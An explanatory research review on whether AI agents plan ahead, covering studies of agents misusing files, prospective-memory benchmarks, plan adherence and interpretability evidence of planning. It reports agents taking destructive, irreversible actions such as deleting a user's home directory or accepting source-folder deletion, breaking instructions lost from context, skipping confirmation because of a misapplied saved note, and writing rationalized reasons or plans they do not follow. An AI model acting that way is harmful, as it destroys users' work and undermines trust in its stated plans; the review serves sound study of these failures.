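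For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The collection includes 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that hadn't been shown to cause harm.

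Of the incidents and attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 31 percent were easy to reverse, for example with Git, and 29 percent took substantial effort to reverse. The user permanently lost some of the work in another 17 percent and all of it in 23 percent. Backups could not have prevented all of this harm, since 17 percent of the incidents and attacks were leaks of secrets. Automatic checkpoints also had gaps: *The 290-report study of agent filesystem misuse*, on the YoloFS project's website, attributes 22 reports partly to rollback systems that missed changes made through the shell.

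Many of the agents misunderstood what they were about to do. One tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell expands "~" to that directory's path. The agent apparently expected to remove one stray file, so it would be odd to blame it for not backing up the home directory.

The same team tested how much such misunderstandings matter by giving agents 11 routine-looking commands with hidden destructive effects, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. The researchers then added a file system that took a snapshot after every command and listed the changed files. The agent now noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, including a deployment script's deletion of the source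 folder. The agent could often use a saved state once it saw the damage, but the file system had made the snapshots, so the recoveries aren't evidence of preparation.

Collections like this one can't show how often agents fail to make backups, because they leave out changes that caused no lasting loss. Suppose one agent makes 100,000 risky changes and backs up the files before 95,000 of them. If 1 percent of changes go wrong, 950 failures have a backup and 50 don't. Users restore the backed-up files and report only the 50 losses. A second agent that makes 5,000 risky changes and never backs anything up would also produce 50 reports. In both cases every report describes a missing backup, although the first agent made backups 95 percent of the time.

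The number of reports also depends on how many people use a product and how often they complain in public. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports and Gemini for 32, but we can't compare their rates without knowing how many risky changes each one made.

### How to count unprompted backups

There seems to be no published count of how often agents make backups before risky edits without being told to. Researchers could produce this count from public logs by extending Kim and colleagues' rules for extracting the files that agents view and edit, including through shell commands. The extended rules would also recognize copies, archives, database exports, commits and stashes. Researchers could then check the steps before each risky change for a backup that covers the file or data at risk.

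The count would need several exclusions:

- Backups that the user or the scaffold's prompt asked for, and checkpoints that the scaffold made automatically.
- Commits that only deliver finished work, and stashes that an agent makes to run a test on the old code.
- Copies that the agent makes for some other use, such as a template for a new file.

The researcher should also compare agents under the same scaffold. The scaffold in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) rejects several destructive commands by default, including one that deletes whole folders and one that discards uncommitted work, so an agent using it will have fewer occasions to make a backup.

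As with early reads of a file, the count of backups before risky edits needs a base rate, in this case how often the agent makes a backup before safe edits. The safe edits should resemble the risky ones in file type, file size and tool, and differ mainly in how hard the damage would be to reverse. Two people should also label a sample of edits for risk without seeing whether the agent made a backup, since knowing this could make an edit look riskier.

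Another drawback of public logs is that many come from bug-fixing benchmarks, where the agent works on a disposable copy of a project already under version control. Backups are worth little there, so even an agent with excellent lookahead might rarely make them. Logs of database changes, system administration and work on untracked files would be more informative.

### Notes for later steps

An agent can also lose information when a long session fills the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can read at once, because many scaffolds then replace older messages with a summary. In 28 of the 290 reports, the agent broke an instruction that had dropped out of the context in this way. An agent that writes such an instruction to a file beforehand has prepared for the loss, but the note helps only if the agent rereads it and acts on it at the right time.

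Prospective memory is psychologists' term for the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested it in eight language models with a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step the model read a short scene, chose how to continue an everyday activity such as making breakfast, and decided whether any of its deferred tasks were due. The week contained 81 scored tasks, such as taking medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opened, and 74 decoys. Some tasks were canceled or rescheduled, and seven began on one day and came due on another. The model also had to check 11 hidden sources of information, including the clock and email, to notice that some tasks were due.

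Liu and Gabriel scored the models with

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of tasks done when due, FP the number of actions taken when they weren't due, and FN the number of due tasks missed. A model can't get a high score by doing everything at every step, because the false alarms count against it.

| Setup | Average F1 over eight models | False alarms | Tasks done across days |
|---|---|---|---|
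| No support | 60.0% | 199 | 44.6% |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 37.5% |
| Optional reminders | 65.1% | 178 | 50.0% |
| Automatic reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 35.7% |

The to-do list held pending tasks, their cues and their status, and the model updated it at every step. It reduced false alarms by a third but raised the average score by less than three points. It helped six models and hurt two, GPT-5.3-Codex and Mistral Large. It did not help with tasks that spanned several days, where one might expect notes to be most useful. The models completed 21 of 56 such tasks with the list and 25 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

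With optional reminders, the model could opt in to a regular prompt to check the hidden sources. This setup had the highest average, but most of the gain came from one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0 to 71.9 percent. Without that model, the average gain falls from 5.1 points to 1.5. GPT-5.4 had the highest individual score, 79.1 percent. The paper's abstract gives 65.1 percent as the GPT-5.4 result, but that is the average for all eight models. Each model went through the same simulated week once per setup, so small differences between setups are unreliable.

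Reminders helped little with tasks whose cues were hidden somewhere other than the clock. The models completed 10.0 percent of these tasks with optional reminders and 15.8 percent with automatic reminders every 30 minutes. They may have remembered what they intended to do but failed to check whether the cue had appeared.

A note can also do harm if the agent applies it in the wrong situation. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a file added that morning and tells it not to bother confirming. The agent saves a note that this user wants no requests for approval, "even for irreversible actions." Later the user asks the agent to remove a step that reapplies a storage system's access policy. In ten runs without the note, the agent never acted unsafely. But an agent that follows the note would skip the confirmation that would protect the user here.

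PM-Bench measures whether models act on intentions, and its to-do list was part of the setup, so it doesn't show whether an agent would write a useful note unprompted. A researcher could test this by telling an agent that the scaffold will clear its context after the next step, and varying whether the rest of the task requires an account number the agent has just seen. An agent that saves everything out of habit would write the number down in both cases. An agent that looks ahead should save it mainly when the task requires it, if writing notes takes enough effort to make the agent selective.

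## What stated plans and internal activity add to the evidence

An agent that writes a note for a later step has put that step into words, and agents can also do this when they give reasons for ordinary actions. Suppose the invented log had kept its reasoning text, and just before step 2 the agent had written, "I will need this file's layout when I add the migration." That sentence represents a later step, as the definition of lookahead requires. The definition also requires that this representation influenced the choice, which the sentence can't establish by itself.

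When an agent states a reason for reading a file, it may have been about to read the file anyway and then produced a reason to fit. Models do something similar with answers. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that models biased toward a wrong answer frequently write explanations that rationalize it. The agent may instead produce the reason and the action together because they usually appeared together in its training data.

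A researcher can test whether an agent's written reason for reading a migration file influences that choice by replacing the reason with a neutral sentence, such as "I have now listed the project's files," and letting the agent choose its next action a hundred times. If the agent reads the file as often as before, the written reason made little difference. This result alone wouldn't show that the agent was acting from habit, because it might still have represented the coming migration internally.

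### Whether agents carry out their plans

A plan written in advance contains more claims than a single sentence, and a researcher can check them against the rest of the log. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, using plans that the models wrote themselves rather than plans set by a scaffold. They tested three models on household tasks (ALFWorld), web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and bug reports (SWE-bench Verified).

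The study had three conditions. In the first, a ReAct agent chose one action at a time without declaring a plan. In the second, the model wrote a plan, which then stayed in a ReAct agent's context. In the third, the model declared one of four kinds of plan, and a program ran a procedure built for that kind. Only the second condition shows whether agents keep to a plan on their own, because in the third the program enforces the order.

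To check the order, a program removed any text in the plan that didn't describe an action, then looked for a logged action to match each remaining step. A run kept its plan's structure if every step had a match and the matches came in the planned order, even if there were other actions between them.

The table shows the share of runs that kept their plan's structure in the second condition. The last two columns give the range across the three models.

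| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% | 36.5–49.6% | 0–1.2% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% | 24.8–39.2% | 8.6–12.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% | 13.3–25.6% | 5.6–21.2% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% | 59.1–68.7% | 18.4–52.3% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 percent across three benchmarks. That range leaves out WebArena, where the agents did better, and Gemma 4's 12.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified, even though that benchmark is one of the three. The full range is 12 to 68 percent.

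Agents keep longer plans less often partly because of the all-or-nothing rule. If an agent carries out each step in order with probability q, it keeps an n-step plan with probability qⁿ, which shrinks as n grows even if the agent is equally reliable throughout. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept 39.2 percent of its plans of four or five steps, which implies a q of about 0.81. At that rate, it would keep about 26 percent of plans of six or seven steps and 15 percent of plans of eight to ten. The actual figures were fairly close, at 31.2 and 10.0 percent.

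In ALFWorld, by contrast, Gemma 4 kept 49.6 percent of its plans of four or five steps but only 4.8 percent of those with six or seven. A constant q would give about 36 percent for the second group. Many of its longer plans were trees of subgoals, and it kept under 1 percent of these. Such plans may be harder to follow, or just harder for the program to match.

People also find it hard to judge whether an agent kept to its plan. Two annotators agreed on 71 of 100 ALFWorld runs, a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The program agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, so the percentages in the table are rough.

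Adding the plan to the context changed the share of tasks solved by between −2.4 and +4.4 percentage points, depending on the model and the tasks. In ALFWorld, a judging model's ratings of the plans barely correlated with success (0.18 at most). We would expect these results if the agents mostly acted as they would have without a plan, though they could also have acted differently and succeeded about as often.

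### Good reasons to abandon a plan

An agent that departs from its plan may be looking ahead better than one that follows it. Oota and colleagues describe an ALFWorld run in which the agent planned to deliver a pillow to the sofa and then look around for a second one. Both pillows turned out to be on the same armchair, so the second search was unnecessary. The order check doesn't account for plan revisions, so it counts sensible replanning as a failure. For a separate score, a judging model compares the log with the agent's latest explicit revision of its plan.

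Plans are especially likely to need revision when they cover places the agent hasn't seen. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents fetch a coin from one of nine rooms without a map. Conservative agents relied only on what they had observed and planned as far as the next unexplored room. Aggressive agents filled in the missing connections with assumptions and planned all the way to the coin. Some aggressive agents also received statistics, for example that one room lies directly east of another 86 percent of the time.

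The aggressive and conservative agents solved similar shares of the problems, but the aggressive agents made far more failed attempts. Without statistics, the aggressive agents needed about as many model calls as the conservative ones. With statistics, they needed about 40 percent fewer.

If a plan relies on five such connections, each independently correct 86 percent of the time, it works as written in 0.86⁵ ≈ 47 percent of cases. An agent that always followed its plan would fail more often than not, so we should expect a good agent to deviate from many plans of this kind.

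Huang and colleagues also report that the models treated the statistics nearly as facts. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it sounds, because the prompts told the aggressive agents to fill in every missing fact. The measured agents also wrote their assumptions in PDDL, a formal planning language in which they had no convenient way to record an 86 percent chance. The prompts also determined how far ahead each agent planned, so a long plan in these logs doesn't show how far the agent would have planned ahead without being asked.

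### Training agents to write forecasts

Agents can learn to write about the future without getting better at their tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, trained a two-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. Before each action, it had to write a block containing the steps it expected, some keywords, an assessment of the plan and its confidence. It used this format correctly 99.86 percent of the time, but its average score on seven sets of questions was 37.4, compared with 38.2 for the same model trained without the blocks. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 47.0 with the blocks and 46.1 without them. Two other small models showed similarly small differences.

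In one example, the question was who threw the overalls in Mistress Murphy's chowder. The model wrote that the search results "will provide a direct answer" and rated its confidence in its plan at 100 percent. In the same response, it also wrote that it wasn't getting the right results, although the example contains no earlier search.

Zhang and colleagues call this the format-capability gap. They reduced it by adding similar blocks to a much larger collection of agent logs at an earlier stage of training. Another model wrote those blocks after reading what came later in each log, so they described what actually happened next. After this earlier stage, training with the blocks scored 41.8, compared with 39.9 without them.

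These scores measure answers rather than forecasts, and an accurate forecast may still not help. A final stage of training rewarded the forecasts more directly. The reward for a confidence level q was

R = I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is 90 percent confident gets 0.99 when it is right and −0.81 when it is wrong, so overconfidence is costly.

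A second reward depended on whether the predicted keywords turned up later in the run. The model could easily earn it with vague keywords. In one training example, the keywords were "agent, target, biographical, fact, search," which would suit almost any question about a person. Removing the keyword reward lowered the final score only from 50.6 to 50.1.

A forecast in a log is better evidence if it is specific. One way to check this is to compare it with forecasts from other runs of the same kind. A forecast such as "I will have to run the tests" comes true in nearly every coding run, regardless of which run it was written in, while "The test will fail until the settings file has a default zone" would come true in very few.

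### Reading activity and then changing it

A model may also represent a later step without writing anything about it. As it processes each token, a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A researcher can train a small program, called a probe, to predict what the model will write later from its activations at an earlier point. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the later text, but the model may not be using it. To test whether it is, the researcher changes the activations, for example by subtracting the pattern that stands for a later word, and checks whether the later output changes.

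The clearest case is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it." Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations contained features for "rabbit" and "habit." It then wrote that his hunger was "like a starving rabbit." When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote instead that his hunger was "a powerful habit." They could also make the line end with "green," an unsuitable word, by injecting the pattern for it. Nainani, Watts and colleagues retell this case in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), as do Maar and colleagues.

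The words before the rhyme matter most, because suppressing "rabbit" at the start of the line should not have removed the comparison with a starving animal if the model picked its rhyme only on reaching the end. The experiment resembles a devaluation test in that it removes the planned ending and checks whether the steps toward it disappear too. However, it covered only a few examples, and outside researchers can't repeat it because the model is proprietary.

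### Planning and improvising

Nainani and colleagues turned the rhyme experiment into general criteria. Suppose a model is about to write token y_n, and will later write y_m. An internal feature counts as a plan for y_m if it promotes y_m and if suppressing it early

- changes y_n,
- changes at least one token between y_n and y_m, and
- removes y_m from the output.

If the feature affects the output only just before y_m, the model is improvising.

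Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met the criteria for planning. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word, where cues about sound and compulsion ("had to grab") seem to have combined to produce it. The model improvised a good rhyme, so someone reading only the text couldn't have told it apart from a planned one.

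On simple programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. In one problem, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which meant writing the index 1 near the end of the line. A feature for that "1" was already active at the word "sorted." When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed its test.

Nainani and colleagues left out cases where the later token already appeared in the prompt, because a feature for that token might only reflect the prompt. The same problem arises with agents whenever the user's request names a file the agent will need later.

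Maar and colleagues found planning much more widely, in all 23 open models they tested, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model toward a rhyme, they averaged its activations over lines ending in that rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token, usually the last word of a couplet's first line. The second line then tended to end in the target rhyme, and the words leading up to it changed too. After "Soaring above," for example, Gemma 2 9B continued with "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing."

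Changing the activations of the first line's last word may only change the model's record of how that line ended. That would alter the rhyme even in a model that chooses its rhyme at the last moment, so the changes earlier in the second line are better evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the second line's final word, then had the model fill in the ending again. All the models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, which means the rest of the line had been written to fit it. In a separate experiment with questions, steering a model toward an answer beginning with a consonant made it write "a" more often and "an" less often before the answer.

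This seems to conflict with the result for Gemma-2-2B, since some of the 23 models were even smaller. But Nainani and colleagues looked for a particular word in one couplet, while Maar and colleagues looked for a rhyming sound over hundreds of lines. A model could prepare to end a line with a certain sound before it has selected the word.

### Computed for later or only useful later

A later step may use earlier activity that the model did not compute for that step. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two possibilities. In "pre-caching," the model computes something to help with later tokens, even though it is irrelevant to the next one. With "breadcrumbs," whatever helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones.

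To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models. In normal training, errors on later tokens also adjust the computation at earlier positions. Myopic training blocks this, so it does not reward computing anything early for later use. On an artificial task where computing ahead was useful, they found clear evidence that normally trained models pre-cache. On ordinary text, the results fit breadcrumbs better, although pre-caching increased with model size.

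The same distinction applies to actions. Reading the old migration at step 2 resembles pre-caching, while a useful comment that the search at step 3 happens to find is a breadcrumb.

But pre-caching isn't necessarily lookahead. Training may have built in a computation because it helped with later tokens, much as it can build in a habit of making backups. The model would then prepare for later tokens without representing them on this occasion. The rhyme experiments are stronger evidence of lookahead because the model represented the later word or sound itself, and changing that representation altered the words leading up to it.

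### How far ahead the activity reaches

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, estimated the planning horizon in the text that models write while they reason. They studied two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller one that they had trained on the same 12 kinds of task. For each model, they trained probes to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer from the activations at each token.

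For the smaller model, the probes' top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time only up to two tokens ahead. The probes could predict further ahead on tasks with very regular reasoning, such as counting. They predicted the length of the reasoning poorly on most tasks, and where they did well, the length of the question was often enough to predict it.

In one task, the model had to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The probe predicted the final answer no better than guessing after the model had counted the fourth-, third- and second-to-last digits, with accuracies of 49, 51 and 51 percent. After the last digit, its accuracy was 97 percent.

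Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "myopic" horizon, which fairly describes how well their probes could predict exact tokens and answers. But a person counting digits one at a time could have a complete plan for getting the answer without knowing it before the last digit. Similarly, an agent can expect to write a migration without having chosen its eighth word. And because Xu and colleagues read the activations without changing them, they can't show which information the models were using.

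Models may also plan further ahead as a run goes on. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had two models with seven and eight billion parameters write 69 sequences of 60 guesses at people's heights. They then tested how much of the variation in later guesses they could explain from the activations at one point. That share dropped quickly with distance, but at a fixed distance of eight tokens it rose as the sequences went on, to almost 80 percent for one model and close to 100 percent for the other. Yan and colleagues think that models plan more consistently once the context contains more of their own text. The sequences may also have become more repetitive, since the models always chose their most likely token, and repetitive text is easier to predict without any planning.

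Horizons measured in tokens are hard to convert into agent steps. A single step can contain hundreds of tokens, so a payoff lag of seven steps may span several thousand. An agent can cover that distance by writing down its plan, or by working out again from the user's request what it still has to do. An agent with an internal horizon of two tokens could therefore still prepare well for something an hour away.

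### The missing experiment

Evidence of planning in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, came first from behavior and later from internal activity. Guez, Mirza and colleagues reported in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) that a network trained only by reward solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving. This suggested that the network was planning, but the extra time might have helped for some other reason. Bush and colleagues later read such a network's planned moves from its activations and changed its behavior by altering those activations. Their results make the planning explanation much stronger.

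No published study seems to do this for preparatory actions in long tool-using runs. Such a study would probably have to use an open model, since outside researchers don't have access to the activations of the leading commercial ones. A good first case would be the step 2 action, where the agent reads the migration file. Researchers could write pairs of requests about the database in which only one request of each pair requires a new migration. They would then use a probe, just before the agent chooses whether to read the old file, to try to predict whether the agent will later write a new one.

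The probe might recognize the wording of the request rather than anything about the future. The researchers should therefore test it on requests with unfamiliar phrasing, although even then it might detect only that the request calls for a migration. They would next suppress the pattern that the probe found. If the pattern represents the coming migration and causes the agent to read the old migration file, suppressing it should make the agent skip that file but still open files it needs immediately. Adding the pattern when no migration is required should make the agent open the old migration file. As a control, the researchers would suppress an unrelated pattern of the same size.
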